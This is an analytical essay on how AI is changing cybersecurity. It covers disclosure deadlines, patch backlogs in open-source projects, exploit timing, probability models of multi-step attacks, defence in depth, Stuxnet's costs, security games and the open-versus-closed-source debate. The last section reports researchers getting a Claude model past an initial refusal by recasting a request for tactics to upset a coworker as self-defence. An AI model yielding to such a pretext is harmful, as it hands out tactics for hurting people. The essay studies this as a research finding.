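Finders usually keep a flaw secret while maintainers work on it, up to a deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic explained that the old deadline was based on other people being unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and that AI has made them more likely to find it. If someone else would take 180 days on average to find a given flaw, the chance that they find it is about 39 per cent within 90 days and 15 per cent within 30.

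A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. A 30-day deadline for the PHP flaws would have passed on 23 September, two days after the team acknowledged the reports and four weeks before it released a fix. Anthropic says it will negotiate longer deadlines for some flaws that are slow to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure.

### What a patch reveals

A patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, and the changed lines point to the mistake. An attacker who would otherwise have to search millions of lines may need to study only a few dozen. The flaw remains on every computer that hasn't been updated, so attackers can try to exploit it before users install the patch.

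AI has made attackers faster. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a system built to exploit flaws faster.

The harm from faster exploits depends on how quickly users update. If half of the remaining users install a patch every ten days, an attack one day after the patch's release instead of three raises the exposed share only from 81 to 93 per cent. If half of them install it every day, the same change raises the share from 12.5 to 50 per cent. Faster exploits therefore do the most harm to people who used to be safe because they updated promptly.

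Attackers sometimes don't need the finished patch. Anil Madhavapeddy is a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. According to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026), his website began receiving probes for one type of flaw about ten minutes after a patch for it went up for discussion. Releasing a fix within a week or two would normally have been reasonable.

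Websites receive automated probes all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. But Schneier (2026) reports in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that Madhavapeddy also found his own AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. A rumour, like a patch, narrows the search, though less precisely. This is a particular problem for open-source projects, which often discuss fixes in public before releasing them.

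### Discovery and repair in 2026

The number of known flaws has grown quickly. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the main public catalogue of software flaws by 13 November. Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI.

Some of the new flaws are serious. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the number of flaws recorded each month rose from 4,235 in October 2025 to 17,001 in October 2026, and the share rated high or critical rose from 41 to 50 per cent. However, the organisations that record flaws differ in how they report them.

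VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. At a constant share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones, or about 1,400 instead of 700. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a similar finding from Google, that the number of exploitations had almost doubled. But VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, which its researcher Patrick Garrity discussed on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), found no growth in the number of exploited flaws from the year before. The increase may have come later in the year, or the two companies may be counting different things.

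Large companies can repair far more flaws than they used to. Microsoft's monthly release fixed 80 flaws in November 2025 (Ullrich, 2025, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for November 2025*) and 418 in August 2026 (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*). In October 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

Open-source projects have had more trouble keeping up with repairs. Anthropic searches them for flaws with Mythos and other Claude models, and its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) tracks what happens to the findings.

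| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the AI models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reported findings had passed outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings. It says that human review limits the whole process and that many confirmed flaws are still unreported.

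The backlog of unpatched flaws has tripled since May, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to a copy of the dashboard's figures at Openwall (2026). Over the next five months or so, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched ones by about three.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The dashboard's figure of 629 fixes differs mostly because it uses a different definition. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 counts ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629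 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied.

Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms don't hold up. It says that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, but the dashboard's count rose from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. VulnCheck also treats more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Garrity's September review has better evidence of rediscovery in the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

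This is partly because many reports are wrong or describe minor problems. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

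Attackers who use AI get false leads too, but they can drop a doubtful finding, while a maintainer who ignores one may leave users exposed. Anthropic said in its May 2026 update that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to report them more slowly. Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This saves them the work of keeping those flaws secret, but attackers can read the reports too.

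### Automated patching

AI can also write patches. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* notes that systems from the competition also found and patched real flaws that nobody had known about.

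A program can check a patch by running the exploit again and then running the project's tests. But tests cover only some of what users rely on, so a maintainer usually has to read the patch and decide whether to accept it. If AI writes patches faster than people can review them, the backlog moves from writing to review. Users then have to install the accepted patch.

An organisation that repairs its own systems avoids several of these steps. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports far more fixes than the 629 in open-source projects. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an internal issue may be much smaller than a flaw in a published program, but Anthropic didn't need to persuade outside maintainers to act.

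### Whether defenders can use up the flaws

Optimists expect defenders to search their own code first and eventually run out of flaws to fix. Their best example is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Mozilla had used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox 150, ten times as many as with an earlier Claude model. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites Mozilla as a team that can find and fix hundreds of flaws in one release cycle. Mozilla can accept its own patches and send them directly to most users through automatic updates.

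Others think flaws will be found faster than they can be repaired. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described a search of the Linux kernel with older GPT models. According to WeLiveSecurity, his team found about 300 flaws at first, about 600 after giving the models better workflows, and about 1,000 after training them on known flaws. The team found flaws faster than it could write reports with proposed fixes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* likewise identifies people as the bottleneck.

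In the WeLiveSecurity article, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same talk. He suggests that AI might eventually work through the flaws in old software while developers use it to check new software before release, though he admits this may be "misplaced optimism". deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, also expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous transition. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* similarly suggests that a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the transition will last and how much damage attackers will do during it.

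So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI has helped defenders find. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports VulnCheck's view that AI was helping research more than exploitation. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. But defenders found and reported these flaws, and attackers don't publish the ones they find. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker Google had seen with what it believed was an AI-assisted exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

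The most useful evidence would come from searching the same code again after repairing it. Suppose a first search finds 271 flaws, a second with the same model and effort finds 90, and a third finds 30. That model has probably found nearly everything it can, and the total will be about 400. If the later searches instead find 260 and 250, most of the flaws are still to be found. Researchers would have to count flaws in old and new code separately, since each release can add flaws, and repeat the search with newer models. We can't tell from the Linux and Firefox results how many flaws remain after repair.

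Data on when attackers first used each exploited flaw would also help. If they mostly start before a patch exists, defenders need to find and fix flaws sooner. If they mostly start afterwards, installing patches faster would help more.

The totals in the public catalogue can't settle the question, because Epoch AI counts flaws by publication date, which doesn't distinguish a backlog of old discoveries from a wave of new ones. The monthly total rose by only about 1 per cent in November 2026, after growing by at least 13 per cent in each of the previous six months. That could be the start of a peak, but Help Net Security warns that a dip often just means people were ill or on holiday. By 5 December the catalogue had gained another 3,291 flaws, a faster daily rate than in November.

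## Repeated attempts, attacks in several steps, and detection

Even with a working exploit, an attack can fail because the target has already installed the patch or someone notices in time to stop it. People who say that an attacker needs only one success usually assume the attacker can ignore such failures and try again.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

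1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one attempt in a hundred works, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 459. To hold the attacker's overall chance to 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts, the defender would have to stop all but about one attempt in 100,000.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. Suppose an attacker's only exploit works on the 1 per cent of companies that haven't installed a certain patch. Trying it once on each of 100 unrelated companies gives a 63 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. If the attacker instead tries it 100 times on the same company, the chance is still 1 per cent, because an exploit that fails there once will fail every time. Repetition therefore helps an attacker with one exploit and one target much less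 than one who will accept any target or has many different flaws to try.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker less when each failure costs money. If each attempt costs $1,000 and one in a hundred works, the attacker will spend $100,000 on average to succeed once, so the attack is worthwhile only if success is worth more than that. Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. If Herley's retailer allowed ten guesses a day at a random password of six lower-case letters, an attacker who guessed for a year would have about a one in 85,000 chance of success.

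### Attacks in several steps

An intruder often has to do more than break into one computer. To steal a company's customer records, they may have to get a malicious file past the email filter, run it, find an administrator's password, move to the computer that holds the database and copy the data out. If there are *k* steps, and each goes unnoticed with probability *q* independently of the others, the intruder gets through with probability *q*ᵏ. With *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, that is about 35 per cent, so the defender catches about 65 per cent of intruders despite having only a 10 per cent chance of noticing each step.

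The 35 per cent chance of success is for a single attempt. If intruders can start again without penalty after being caught, and the defender learns nothing, ten independent attempts have a 98.6 per cent chance of at least one success. But if the first detection ends the campaign, for example because the police arrest the intruder, the chance stays at 35 per cent however many attempts the intruder had planned.

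Most cases lie somewhere between. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a detection ends the campaign. Each attempt ends the campaign in success with probability *s* and in failure with probability (1 − *s*)*d*. Otherwise the intruder tries again. An intruder who never gives up voluntarily will therefore succeed in the end with probability *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*). For the ten-step attack, this gives:

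| Chance that a detection ends the campaign | Chance that the intruder eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 100% | 35% |

Defenders can get a similar benefit by learning from each attempt. Suppose that *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.8 after the first detection, to 0.7 after the second, and so on. The first three attempts then succeed with probabilities of about 35, 11 and 3 per cent, and the intruder's overall chance of success never exceeds 44 per cent.

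Either side can therefore have the better odds, depending on how many steps the attack takes and the consequences of a failed attempt. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, including "attackers only need one success," and nine that defenders do, including "attackers must penetrate all defenses."

### The intruder's dilemma

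The first argument is still the better known. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, lists it among attackers' structural advantages. But people who investigate break-ins have long objected to it. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) accepted that in most organisations an intruder who controls one computer can quickly take over others. Bejtlich's "intruder's dilemma" is that the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to start responding. Each further computer the intruder enters can produce more signs, so someone is more likely to notice a larger break-in.

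In *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, Magonia argues that defenders can detect an intruder at nearly every stage of a typical attack, sometimes even while the intruder is registering web addresses for later use. An intruder who runs code on one machine hasn't yet succeeded, because they still have to do something with it. Magonia concedes that some attacks steal passwords as soon as they run, but says these are usually the first stage of a longer attack. The research firm Securosis accepts the saying for defenders who care only about keeping intruders out. Defenders who aim to detect and contain intruders can reverse it, since with each added barrier or monitor, the attacker has more to get right.

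The two dilemmas aren't exact opposites, though. In the defender's dilemma, one mistake lets the intruder in, while in Bejtlich's version, one mistake by the intruder only starts a response, which may fail or come too late. According to Security Magazine, interfering with a single step is enough to foil an attack, but the attacker then has to adjust tactics. An attacker who can do that can try again.

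Detection often comes late. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and in espionage cases the median was 122 days. In 34 per cent of all cases the victim first heard of the break-in from an outside organisation, and in 14 per cent from the attackers. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that secretly keeps a way in open, went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep activity records for only 90 days, so by then the victims couldn't tell how the intruders had got in.

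These figures probably overstate the usual delay before detection, since a company that stops an attack within minutes has little reason to call in investigators. But they show that the time an attack takes matters as much as the number of steps. Suppose that the chance of detection is the same every day and that half of all intruders go unnoticed for at least 14 days. An intruder who needs two days then has a 91 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 5 per cent for one who needs 60 days. If the median were 122 days, as it is for spies, the chance of going unnoticed for 60 days would be 71 per cent.

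Criminals have also shortened some of the gaps between steps. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another, which does the damage. According to Mandiant, the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Defenders now have almost no time to catch the first group before the second arrives.

The most persistent intruders also undermine the assumption that each step is a separate chance to catch them. Mandiant found that they often used genuine passwords and hid in equipment that the victim's monitoring software didn't cover. If one stolen administrator password makes all ten steps look like normal work, an intruder who gets past the first check will get past the rest, so the chance of success is 90 per cent, not 35. Bejtlich argued in 2009 that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can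 see, and that the team often doesn't control the computers it would need to watch.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth places several barriers between an attacker and the target. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and each barrier independently stops nine attempts in ten. With one barrier, at least one attempt is almost certain to succeed. With three barriers, each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance, and the attacker's overall chance is about 10 per cent. A fourth barrier cuts it to 1 per cent. With each new barrier, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to keep the same overall chance.

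This works only if the barriers fail independently. Two firewalls from the same manufacturer may share a flaw, and an attacker who knows it can pass both as easily as one.

The calculation also leaves out how much each side chooses to spend. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) models that choice for two kinds of system. A series system works only if every component works, so an attacker needs to disable just one. The attacker has to disable every component of a parallel system, which works as long as any one of them does. Barriers placed one behind another count as a parallel system because the target is safe while any of them holds.

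In Hausken's model, the attacker and the defender decide at the same time how much effort to put into each component. If the defender puts in *t* and the attacker *T*, the component survives with probability

*t*ᵐ / (*t*ᵐ + *T*ᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. A defender who puts in twice as much effort as the attacker saves the component two times in three if *m* = 1, and four times in five if *m* = 2.

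Suppose a system is worth $27 million to each side, *m* is 1, and each unit of effort costs the attacker twice as much as the defender. Hausken's formulas then give these results, with money in millions of dollars.

| System | Chance it survives | Spending by each side | Defender's net gain | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 2/3 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Two in series | 4/9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
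| Two in parallel | 8/9 | 4 | 20 | −1 |

With a single component, the defender gains four times as much as the attacker. With two in series, the attacker gains more than the defender, even though its effort costs twice as much. Each side spends the same share of what the system is worth to it, and both spend less on each component as the number of components grows. If some components in a series system are easier to attack than others, the attacker can concentrate on those, while the defender has to protect them all. In a parallel system, the defender can concentrate on the components that are cheapest to protect.

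However, a series system doesn't always favour the attacker. If *m* is 2 instead of 1, the attacker in the second row would spend more than they could expect to gain. Hausken concludes that the attacker then gives up, and that the defender keeps the whole value of the system while spending almost nothing. The second conclusion is doubtful, because an attacker facing almost no defence would benefit from attacking, so the defender has to keep spending to deter attacks.

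Most real systems combine the two arrangements, and Hausken shows that it matters how they are combined. Suppose a website needs a server and a database, and each machine survives an attack half the time. The owner can afford two of each. If either server can work with either database, the site survives with probability ¾ × ¾, or 56 per cent. If the owner instead builds two separate sites, each with its own server and database, at least one survives with probability 1 − ¾ × ¾, or 44 per cent. Hausken proves that backing up each component is always better than duplicating the whole chain when the components are alike, both sides face equal costs, and there are as many components in parallel as in series.

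### What Stuxnet cost

The United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, to sabotage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The attack required several steps. The plant's computers were not connected to the internet, so the worm had to get in on removable drives. It then had to find particular Siemens controllers and make the centrifuges fail.

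In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Slayton used Stuxnet to test the belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. According to the estimates summarized in Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attack probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the defence only tens of millions. Slayton's policy brief for International Security attributes most of the attackers' expense to intelligence. They needed to know how Iran's engineers ran the centrifuges. Engineers tend to pass on such details in person rather than in writing, so spies had to collect them on the ground. Breaking into an ordinary computer network is much cheaper.

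The brief also calls Stuxnet relatively ineffective, because it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. The attack may still have been worth its cost. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, so even a two-month delay would be worth over $1.6 billion. Slayton therefore argues that any measure of the balance should include what each side stands to gain, and should apply only to a particular operation between particular opponents.

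An earlier estimate, in Malone's (2012) master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, points the other way, with the attack at $4.7 million and the defence at $34.3 million. The attack figure covers ten people's salaries for four years, their computing, one centrifuge for testing and an extra 25 per cent for secrecy. It leaves out the spying, which Slayton considers the largest expense. The defence figure is a guess at one year's spending on protecting Iran's whole nuclear programme, including physical security, most of which Iran would have needed even without Stuxnet. Malone acknowledges that the data are very rough. Slayton's estimate is more convincing because it includes what the attackers had to learn as well as what they had to write.

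Stuxnet is only one case, however, and Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that it is probably an outlier, since few targets are as isolated and well protected as Natanz. Slayton replies that the case deserves study whether or not it is typical, because Stuxnet caused physical effects through cyberspace, which many states want to do. Slayton also stresses that the figures are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Estimates for other operations are no more precise. Lohn notes that published costs of cyberattacks differ by a factor of a million.

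Valeriano suggests estimating the chance of success from public reports of break-ins and from war games. Slayton doubts that either would work. Successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the effort a break-in takes, and many victims don't disclose break-ins. In 2015 Slayton asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful break-in usually took. The organiser said they didn't count, because dividing an intrusion into separate "attempts" and recording each one would distract the people carrying it out. Both *p* and *n* in the formula for repeated attempts are therefore hard to measure, even in an exercise where the organisers could watch both sides.

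## Who moves first and what each side knows

A designer usually has to act first. Liberty Global could read the 2017 tax law before planning Project Soy, but Congress had to write the law without seeing the plan. The formulas for repeated attempts left this out because they gave each attempt a fixed chance of success, whereas an attacker who can study the defence will pick the attack most likely to beat it.

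### One guard and two doors

Suppose a building has two doors and one guard. A thief who gets through the first door takes goods worth 3, and one who gets through the second takes goods worth 1. The guard can watch only one door and always stops a thief who tries it. The owner's losses are:

| | Thief tries the first door | Thief tries the second door |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the first door | 0 | 1 |
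| Guard at the second door | 3 | 0 |

In this zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. A thief who can see the guard will try the other door, so the owner does best by posting the guard at the first door and losing 1. If the guard could instead see the thief coming and reach the right door in time, as some defences that test each input try to do, the owner would lose nothing, so moving second saves the owner 1.

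The owner can do better by choosing at random which door to guard each night. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, meaning a plan that assigns a probability to each action. Suppose the guard stands at the first door with probability 3/4 and at the second with probability 1/4, and the thief knows these probabilities but not which door is guarded that night. The thief gains 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 on average by trying the first door and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 by trying the second. The owner's expected loss falls from 1 to 3/4, and the thief gains nothing by moving after the owner.

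The probabilities have to be right. If the guard tossed a fair coin, the thief would try the first door and gain 1.5 on average, so the owner would have done better to leave the guard at that door every night.

If the thief also uses a mixed strategy, trying the first door with probability 1/4, the owner loses 3/4 on average wherever the guard stands. Since the owner can hold the average loss to 3/4 and the thief can guarantee it, neither can do better against a competent opponent. This average loss is called the value of the game.

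John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has such a value. This is the minimax theorem. If *d* is the defender's mixed strategy, *a* the attacker's, and L(*d*, *a*) the defender's expected loss, then

min(*d*) max(*a*) L(*d*, *a*) = max(*a*) min(*d*) L(*d*, *a*).

Under the minimax theorem, optimal play gives the same expected loss whether the defender or the attacker commits to a mixed strategy first. So if every mixed attack has some defence that holds the expected loss to 3/4, a single mixed defence holds it to 3/4 against every attack. Finding that defence can still take a great deal of computation, as it does for programs that play poker.

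### When drawing lots helps

The guard must keep the draw secret and repeat it. If the guard draws lots on Monday and keeps the same post all week, a thief who looks first will always try the unguarded door and gain 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5 on average. The owner would lose only 1 if the guard never left the first door. If the thief has a probability *r* of seeing where the guard is, the expected loss from drawing lots is 0.75 + 0.75*r*, which exceeds 1 when *r* exceeds one third.

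For drawing lots to be the better choice, the owner must also care about average losses. A guard who always stands at the first door limits the loss to 1, while a guard who draws lots will sometimes lose 3. If losing 3 would ruin the owner, always guarding the first door is better, even though the average loss is higher.

If the owner can't tolerate a single break-in, choosing at random which of the two doors to guard isn't good enough, whatever the odds. The thief's chances of success at the two doors always add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. The owner needs a second guard or a bricked-up door. In any system, an attack has no chance against a random choice of designs only if it fails against every design that might be chosen. Randomizing is therefore completely safe only if each design is already safe, and then the designer doesn't need to randomize.

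Finally, the designs must have different weaknesses. If the building has an unlocked skylight, it makes no difference which door the guard watches. Similarly, running a randomly chosen version of a program won't stop an exploit that works on every version. Some systems can't be random. People need to know the law before they act, so a legislature can't choose a new tax code at random each day, although a tax authority can randomly select which returns to audit.

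### Airports and air marshals

Security forces have used randomised defences for years. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes ARMOR, a program that scheduled road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigned armed marshals to flights. Both programs assume that attackers watch the patrols until they know the probabilities, then choose a target.

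These games aren't zero-sum, because an attacker may value publicity more than the defender minds it. In such games, moving first can be an advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which each side has two actions. The first number in each cell is the defender's gain and the second is the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays *c* | Attacker plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
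| Defender plays *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the defender plays *a*, which gives it more than *b* whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and plays *c*, so the defender gets 1. Now suppose the defender commits in advance to playing *a* 49 per cent of the time and *b* 51 per cent, and the attacker knows it. The attacker would get 0.49 on average from *c* and 0.51 from *d*, so it plays *d*, its best response (the action that does best against a known strategy). The defender then gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average.

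This works only if the attacker is watching. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender can build a reputation for a mixed strategy, but only if the attacker observes the defender's actions over time before acting. Defenders often don't know whether anyone is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games defenders don't need to know, because the best strategy to commit to is also a best response to an attacker who plays well but hasn't watched. Their proof requires that a patrol able to cover a group of targets could also cover any part of the group, and that the attacker strikes only one target. When attackers can strike several at once, the two strategies often differ.

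### Kerckhoffs's principle

The thief in the example may know the probabilities but must not know the draw. Cryptographers similarly divide a cipher into what an enemy may know and what must stay secret. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In the modern version, which Petitcolas gives in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The key is a short secret that the users choose at random, like the guard's draw.

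The main argument for assuming that the enemy knows a cipher's design is practical. Everyone who uses the cipher has a copy of the design, and the enemy needs to capture only one. Users can replace a stolen key in moments, but replacing a stolen design means rebuilding every machine. An army can make this assumption when it designs a cipher and still keep the design secret.

Pavlovic disputes both Kerckhoffs's principle and the Fortification Principle, and argues that they are related. Standard definitions of security let attackers query the system as much as they like, but don't let the system query the attackers. Pavlovic says defenders can improve their odds by studying attackers and hiding their own behaviour.

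Studying an opponent helps as long as the opponent doesn't adapt. In the two-door example, an owner who learns that a certain thief always tries the first door can keep the guard there and lose nothing, instead of 3/4. But if the thief notices and switches doors, the owner loses 1.

Pavlovic's own illustration is a game in which two players push against each other's borders. A defender who holds a compact round territory and only pushes back ends up surrounded by an attacker who can see every weak point. If the defender instead gives up some ground as bait, they can watch the attacker move into it, and they win in the long run. The defender needs enough territory to begin with, though, and the attacker in this game takes every bait, which Pavlovic acknowledges real attackers may not do.

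Pavlovic doesn't expect programs to stay secret, because people can usually work out how they operate. Pavlovic proposes making attacks hard to think of, even for someone who has the code. An extreme, hypothetical example is a cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P and NP differ. An attack on it might exist and be quick to run, but finding it would mean solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics. This protection looks weaker now than in 2011, when it seemed strong, because AI has helped to prove a simpler algebraic variant of P ≠ NP.

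### Open and closed software

AI revived the dispute over secrecy in 2026. In April the scheduling company Cal.com stopped publishing its source code after five years. Co-founder Bailey Pumfleet gave AI-driven attacks as the reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (2026). FOSS Force quotes him comparing open source to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault", but doubts that closing the code will work as well as the company hopes.

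NHS England, which runs the health service in England, ordered staff to make all its code private by default from 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). The trade journal HSJ reports that researchers with access to Anthropic's Mythos had warned it about flaws in open-source software used across the NHS. One of them said restricting access "will not improve security".

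In *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, the UK Government Digital Service advised departments to keep code open by default, arguing that risk depends more on how an organisation designs, configures and controls access to its systems than on whether outsiders can read the code. Willison (2026) dates this advice to 14 May, three days after the NHS deadline, in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*.

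*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) argues mathematically for openness. In its model, each hacker chooses one system to search for flaws. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit or sell them. The two groups are equally skilled, but bad hackers tend to value a flaw more. Searching takes resources only if the system is closed.

Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 4 to a good one, and searching the closed system costs 3. Fewer people search the closed system, so a hacker who does has a 90 per cent chance of finding a flaw first, compared with 50 per cent in the open system.

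| | Expected gain, open system | Expected gain, closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Good hacker | 2 | 0.6 |
| Bad hacker | 5 | 6 |

Secrecy makes a system's flaws harder for everyone to find, but it drives away the people with the least to gain from finding one, who are mostly those who would have reported it. Closed systems are therefore searched mainly by malicious hackers, while well-meaning hackers search open ones.

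Park and Park prove that this happens whenever no hacker would gain by changing their choices. If someone finds a flaw, the finder is more likely to be a bad hacker in the closed system than in the open one. If there are enough hackers, and bad ones are overrepresented among the most motivated, the overall chance that a bad hacker finds a flaw first is also higher in the closed system. Assuming that a fifth of hackers are bad, Park and Park calculated how many hackers would be enough under 54 combinations of assumptions. At most 100 were needed in 48 of them, but 4,303 were needed in the least favourable, where good and bad hackers had nearly the same motives.

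Secrecy can still work in this model if searching the closed system takes so much effort that nobody tries. The proof also relies on the assumption that at least some good hackers can search open systems without effort, which Park and Park defend by noting that people often find flaws by accident.

A bigger weakness is that the model ends when someone finds a flaw, and treats the system as safe if that person is a good hacker. Yet many maintainers have a backlog of reported flaws, and an attacker may find one before they patch it. Park and Park argue that AI would strengthen their result if the backlog discouraged good hackers or if exploits became more profitable. They may be right about who searches which system, but attackers could still exploit a flaw that has been reported and not patched.

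The case for openness is therefore strongest for projects that repair flaws quickly. For slower projects, secrecy might delay attackers, though probably not by much. Closing a public project doesn't erase the copies people have already made, and AI models can find flaws in compiled Windows code.

### Advice that both sides can read

AI models that give advice face a related problem, because they often can't tell who is asking. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said that a coworker might do this to them and they wanted to be prepared, it listed the tactics, which would be just as useful to someone planning to use them.

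Mattsson and colleagues asked whether cleverer advice could help only the defender. Their main theorem, also from October 2026, concerns zero-sum games in which an AI knows the best strategies but the players may be unable to compute them. It shows that these three statements can't all be true:

- In every game, the advice gives the defender enough information to compute their best mixed strategy.
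- In at least one game, the attacker still can't compute theirs.
- Both sides see the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

In the two-door example, suppose the AI announces that the guard should stand at the first door with probability 3/4. The thief can see that the guard uses both posts and that both doors are worth trying. The thief then only has to find the probability *q* of trying the first door that makes the owner's loss the same wherever the guard stands. The loss is 1 − *q* if the guard is at the first door and 3*q* if the guard is at the second, so *q* = 1/4. In a larger game, the hard part is working out which actions the best strategies use. An attacker who learns this from the advice only has to solve a set of linear equations.

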